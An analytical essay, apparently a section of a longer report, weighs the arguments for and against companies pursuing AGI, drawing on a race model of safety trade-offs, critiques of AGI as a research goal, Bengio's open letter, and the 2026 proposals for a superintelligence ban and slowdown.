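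The test is much less informative about companies that adopted the goal after 2022. By then AGI was good for recruitment and share prices, so a believer and an opportunist would have made the same announcement and bought the same chips. Zuckerberg's spending is consistent with either motive. A company would give better evidence of belief if it kept its best researchers on AGI after investors had lost interest, or gave up a profitable product because it was a distraction. Safe Superintelligence has come closest, by forgoing early revenue and refusing to sell itself to Meta.

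Companies' stated motives are weak evidence either way. Of the 45 corporate projects in the 2020 survey, 26 said they wanted to benefit humanity and only three gave profit as a goal, but Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements and suspected that many more of the companies wanted profit. At universities, 12 of the 15 projects gave intellectual reasons. People at companies and universities may have had different motives, but they were also addressing different audiences. The survey separately listed many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, so the term already had some advertising value in 2020.

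A mission can be both sincere and useful as marketing. Musk rewrote the opening of OpenAI's announcement with recruits in mind. Brockman considered telling the candidate who was worried about a pay cut that others had "left more behind".

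## The arguments for and against making AGI a company's goal

A company can sincerely want to build AGI and still be wrong to try. The founders of these companies have made two main arguments for trying: that general intelligence would help solve most other problems, and that somebody will build AGI anyway, so a careful developer should do it first. The arguments appeal to different people. An investor who expects AGI to cure cancer may not mind who builds it, while a researcher who fears that AGI could kill everyone may join a laboratory hoping to make that less likely.

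### The argument from benefits

DeepMind's founders meant to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The reasoning behind a plan like this has five premises:

1. Progress on important problems, such as disease and clean energy, is slow mainly because good thinking is scarce.
2. AGI would make good thinking cheap in every field.
3. People would put the resulting solutions to use.
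4. No safer technology would bring most of the same benefits.
5. The benefits would outweigh the dangers of building AGI.

The first premise is true of some problems. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run an economical fusion power station, and more good thinking would probably help with both. But measles still kills tens of thousands of people a year even though a cheap vaccine has existed since the 1960s, mostly because of poverty, war and a lack of clinics.

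Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mainly challenge the third premise. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the transformation will be slow because people and organisations change slowly. A year earlier, two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks.

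Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the 4 years shrink to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over 8 years to reach patients, which is only about a third less time. A company could start many more trials at once, but only if it found enough hospitals and volunteers.

A believer in AGI can reply that this is too pessimistic, because most drugs that enter trials fail and a better scientist would choose better candidates. AGI might also help people run the trials. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They want to know whether researchers could test drugs partly by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars. But they disagree with AI chief executives who predict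 a century of progress in a few years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a government that wants cures soon might do better to spend additional money on faster trials than on a more capable model.

AlphaFold is the usual counterexample to the fourth premise, since DeepMind built it for one scientific problem and it was never close to AGI. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, objects to the whole aim of building autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. It calls this aim "both unproductive and dangerous", partly because pursuing it concentrates power in an engineering elite, and favours AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. However, the line between specialised and general AI has become harder to draw, because developers now make many specialised tools by adapting general models. A company that wants a good medical assistant therefore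 has a reason to start with a model that can also write code. This supports building fairly general models, but it does not show that anyone needs a system that can do every job without supervision.

The fifth premise depends on both how dangerous AGI is and how much harm waiting would do. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would prevent one in ten of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, which is a terrible loss. But a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would be more than 1,300 times as bad, even without counting future generations. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it made such a catastrophe less likely by more than 0.075 percentage points. The benefits are a good reason to want AGI eventually, but to justify hurrying, a developer has to believe that the danger is tiny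 or that an extra year of safety work would achieve almost nothing.

### The argument for building first

Many founders answer that they cannot choose to wait, because a less careful developer would simply carry on. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk contain an early version of this argument. It has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this company does.
2. The danger depends a good deal on how careful the first developer is.
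3. This company would be more careful than the one it might beat.
4. By taking part, this company would reduce the danger by more than it increased it.

Founders tend to discuss the first three and skip the fourth, which is where the argument most often fails. A careful company reduces the risk by taking part only if

p × (R − r) > a

- p is the chance that the careful company displaces a worse developer, meaning that it reaches AGI first when the worse one otherwise would have.
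- R is the risk of catastrophe if the worse developer is first.
- r is the risk if the careful company is first.
- a is the risk that the careful company adds by speeding up the race.

If the company stays out, the worse developer wins and the risk is R. If it takes part, the risk is p × r + (1 − p) × R + a. Taking part lowers the risk only when the condition above is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if the less careful developer builds AGI (R) and 10% if the company does (r), and that the company has a 30% chance of displacing that developer (p). The company's care then lowers the total risk by 30% of 10 points, or 3 points. If the company adds 2 points of risk by speeding up the race, the total falls from 20% to 19%, and it was right to take part. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 22%, and it would need a better than even chance of displacing the other developer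 to justify taking part. Displacing an equally careful company would not lower the risk, because R − r would be zero.

A new competitor adds risk, a, because it gives its rivals a reason to release models earlier and test them less, attracts investors, and trains researchers who may later leave to start their own companies. But a careful company may also do good without winning, for example if its rivals adopt its safety methods or it persuades a government to pass a sensible law. OpenAI's founders were thinking of this sort of influence when they wrote in the Charter that the company must be at the cutting edge. These benefits belong on the left of the inequality, and they may be most of the case for a company that is unlikely to win.

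The third premise is especially easy to get wrong, because the people who judge whether a company is careful usually own some of it. If three companies each use the numbers above, with an added risk of 2 points, each calculates that it will lower the total risk by 1 point, so all three take part. But if none of them is more careful than the developer they were all worried about, they have displaced nobody worse and together added 6 points of risk, even though each followed the formula correctly.

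Competition may also make a company less careful. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the testing organisation METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. He did not single out Anthropic. The value of r should therefore be the risk the company would run with a rival close behind it, which may be much higher than the risk it would run alone.

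### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how this pressure might operate. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. The model has these parts:

- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
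- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 0, it does not care who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners, so teams gain little by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

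Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, both know these figures, and e is 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The weaker team can beat this by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.4. The weaker team could then only tie by taking no precautions, so it gives up. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

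In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The lead here was 0.3. If e had been 0.5, the leader could have chosen a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would have been 40%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
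|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of this table, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

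The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that finds out it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that finds out it has a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the real field was close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which method would work. Companies have since started publishing test scores with each new model, so they are probably much closer to knowing everyone's capability.

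Outsiders need information about companies' results to notice a dangerous AI system or to check that companies are keeping an agreement. The paper's model leaves out both uses, so it does not show that companies should hide their results. It also leaves out governments, which could require a minimum level of safety. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that developers need a certain amount of safety for their systems to work at all. This is true of everyday reliability, since few customers will pay for an agent that deletes their files, but it is less reassuring about a system that works well until it has a chance to do serious harm. The model's percentages are not predictions, because nobody knows the real value of μ or e.

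The most important feature of the model for the argument about building first is that no team is careful by nature. The teams have the same values, and the winner's safety depends on its lead and on how much its rivals would hate to lose. A new company with excellent intentions would be one more such team, and could be careful only if it were well ahead or its rivals did not much mind its winning.

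Amodei's proposals on China would change both the lead and the enmity. In a September 2026 essay, he called for a global slowdown and for American measures to restrict China's AI. He wrote that the measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In the model, a leader with a wider lead can take more precautions. But the Chinese foreign ministry objected strongly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), and an analyst told the state-run Global Times that the proposals were "hostile". If America's lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. Amodei also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, which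 is harder to get while America is trying to hold China back.

### What happened when careful developers joined

The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic offers some evidence of how the argument works in practice. DeepMind's founders wanted a single team to build AGI safely, but OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with it, and some of OpenAI's own staff later left to found Anthropic. Each group accepted that AGI was coming and that a careful developer should build it, but decided the existing developers were not careful enough.

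They cannot all have been right about this. If Anthropic is the most careful of the three, OpenAI judged itself too generously. If it is not, Anthropic's founders added a competitor for less benefit than they expected. Amodei was still making the claim in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing AI's risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry that month and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported.

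No newcomer has yet displaced an older company. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all still train frontier models, so there are now three teams where there was one. It is easier to see that the newcomers sped up AI development, both from Google's reaction to ChatGPT and from the companies that followed OpenAI's example. The premise that somebody will build AGI anyway has therefore become more plausible since 2015, but partly because people who already believed it acted on it.

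In the founders' defence, p in the formula is about who reaches AGI first, which is still undecided. It's also impossible to know what Google would have done without competition. It might have moved slowly and carefully, or it might have built the same models a few years later with no rival laboratory to employ its critics. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least given safety researchers access to frontier models, which few universities could have offered. But so far there is very little evidence that a founder can replace a worse developer simply by starting a better one. Armstrong and colleagues recommended instead that groups merge or agree on common aims. OpenAI promised in its Charter to assist a careful rival, which would have had this effect, but it has never done so.

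### AGI as a north star

The objections so far accept that AGI is a meaningful goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues reject that starting point in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. A north star is a single aim that guides a whole field, and they argue that AGI makes six existing problems worse:

- The illusion of consensus. People use the term as though they agreed on its meaning, and so never discuss their real disagreements about what to build.
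- Supercharging bad science. With a vague goal, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress, often after the experiment is over.
- Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers treat intelligence as a purely technical matter, although any definition includes a choice about which abilities are worth having. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples.
- The goal lottery. Luck or financial incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit. The paper criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI for reducing complicated questions about society and science to economic value.
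- Generality debt. Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder later.
- Normalised exclusion. The people who will have to live with AI, and experts in other fields, get little say in its goals.

Several of these six ideas clearly apply to companies. Amazon and OpenAI are both pursuing AGI, but Amazon's definition is much easier to meet. A shareholder or regulator who heard both companies use the term might well assume they had the same plan. Generality debt is perhaps the most useful of the ideas. An engineer can test a bridge under the loads it is meant to carry, but a system meant to do anything has no normal operating conditions to test it under.

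The critique is stronger against the way people talk about AGI than against the goal itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule out keeping AGI as a research goal with a better definition, such as one with levels like those the car industry uses for automated driving. But they argue that people like AGI mostly because it unites the field behind one vision, and they want the field to pursue many specific goals instead. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" carry too much hype for a careful definition to overcome.

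The paper's argument is also about a research field rather than a single company. A thousand university groups can sensibly pursue different things, but a company with limited money usually has to choose, and a field with many goals could have room for a few companies that chose AGI. The paper's point about resources partly answers this objection. Even leading universities have only a small part of the computing power that large companies have, so the companies' goal tends to become everyone's. On this view, OpenAI's pursuit of AGI is a smaller problem than the shortage of people with other aims who can afford to train a large model.

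If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings". This is much vaguer than AGI and close to what OpenAI already promises. Their better argument is that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of groups such as patients or students. A company that followed their advice might promise to halve the number of missed cancers in a group of hospitals. It would know afterwards whether it had succeeded, which a company with an AGI mission may not.

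Many researchers seem to share some of this doubt. In March 2025 the AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field, written by a panel of 24 researchers, alongside a survey of 475 people. According to van der Weij's forum summary, 77% of respondents put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% preferred. The Decoder reported that 67% of respondents worked in universities and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij puts the corporate share at 19%.

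This result is weaker evidence against making AGI a goal than it looks. Hardly anyone would vote for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a company could want both AGI and an acceptable balance. Amodei and Altman would probably say they want both. The question measured which aim people put first, not how many would abandon AGI altogether. It is also unclear how many people answered it, since respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 36% answered the questions for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the same share answered those on AGI, the result would come from about 171 people, split roughly 132 to 39.

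The survey also found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Those answers are nearly two years old, and AI has improved a lot since. Researchers who put AGI second because they thought it was far off might answer differently now, though some might have become more worried rather than more enthusiastic.

### Calls to leave the companies

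Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, is among those who became more worried. On 8 October 2026 he addressed an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). In it he admits that he spent years believing whatever let him carry on with work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He describes two versions of the argument for building first. One is that America must reach self-improving AI before China does. The other is that each American company must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. He rejects both, arguing that no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely.

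In terms of the formula, Bengio is saying that r is far too high for every company. If the careful company would run a 19% risk and the worse one 20%, even a certain win for the careful company would lower the risk by only 1 percentage point. This is a serious objection to founding another company. It's less obviously a reason for a safety researcher to resign from an existing company, since the company will go on building AI after they leave. If it replaces them with somebody less careful, or with nobody, the risk goes up.

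Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay at AI companies, chiefly that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He quotes Coxon on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, where people accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part safely. Whether someone should leave depends on what they could change by staying. A researcher is probably more useful inside if they can stop a dangerous release, but not if managers routinely ignore their warnings. Resignations can also do good by informing the public, as Coxon's did, but that effect will fade if they become common.

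The letter is partly meant to recruit people. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in 2026. A critic might see LawZero as one more group that thinks it can build AI more safely than the rest. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, but the comparison is only partly fair. LawZero has less reason to hurry, because it has no shareholders and describes its race as one to avoid losing control of AI.

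### The proposed ban and the companies' answers

Leaving a company does not address the premise that someone else will build AGI, but a law might. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' own summary is slightly broader, because it also covers systems that only match people. Either version would prohibit most of what OpenAI's Charter means by AGI, since a machine that outperformed people at most valuable work would very likely beat them at most cognitive tasks.

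The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A limit on operations is easy to state and hard to dispute, but it measures how much computation went into training a system instead of how dangerous the system is. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable systems below the limit.

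The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some of the companies' own employees support the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most probably end in an existential catastrophe.

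A ban would remove the main excuse for racing, at least among American companies, because none of them could say that a domestic rival would build the technology anyway. It could also backfire if it stopped careful developers in America while less careful ones elsewhere continued. Sanders and Casar try to address this in their bill by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Bengio's letter contains a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors introduced it.

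OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the demand for a halt by offering to slow down. On the day the bill was introduced, their chief executives spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would again, and he denied that it was locked in a race that forced it into rash decisions. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Bengio gave the same meeting a different account of the companies' position, saying that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

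Altman's answer creates a difficulty for OpenAI. If it can slow down without letting a worse developer build AGI first, fear of such a developer cannot be its reason for going fast. But if slowing down would let a worse developer get there first, OpenAI's promise to slow down is unreliable when it would matter most. One way to avoid this problem is to bind every developer at once, as Altman and Brockman proposed in November with their limits on superintelligence.

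Anthropic has been slower to put its views into a bill than into essays. In October someone leaked a draft of federal AI legislation that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, explained that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz (2026), who thought the draft asked for far too little, quotes Cimino at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

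*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that by 1 December Amodei had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. AI safety experts objected that the legislation would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar repeated that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A slowdown would let Anthropic keep its goal and give it more time to reach it safely, while the ban would force it to give up the kind of AI that Amodei expects to build.
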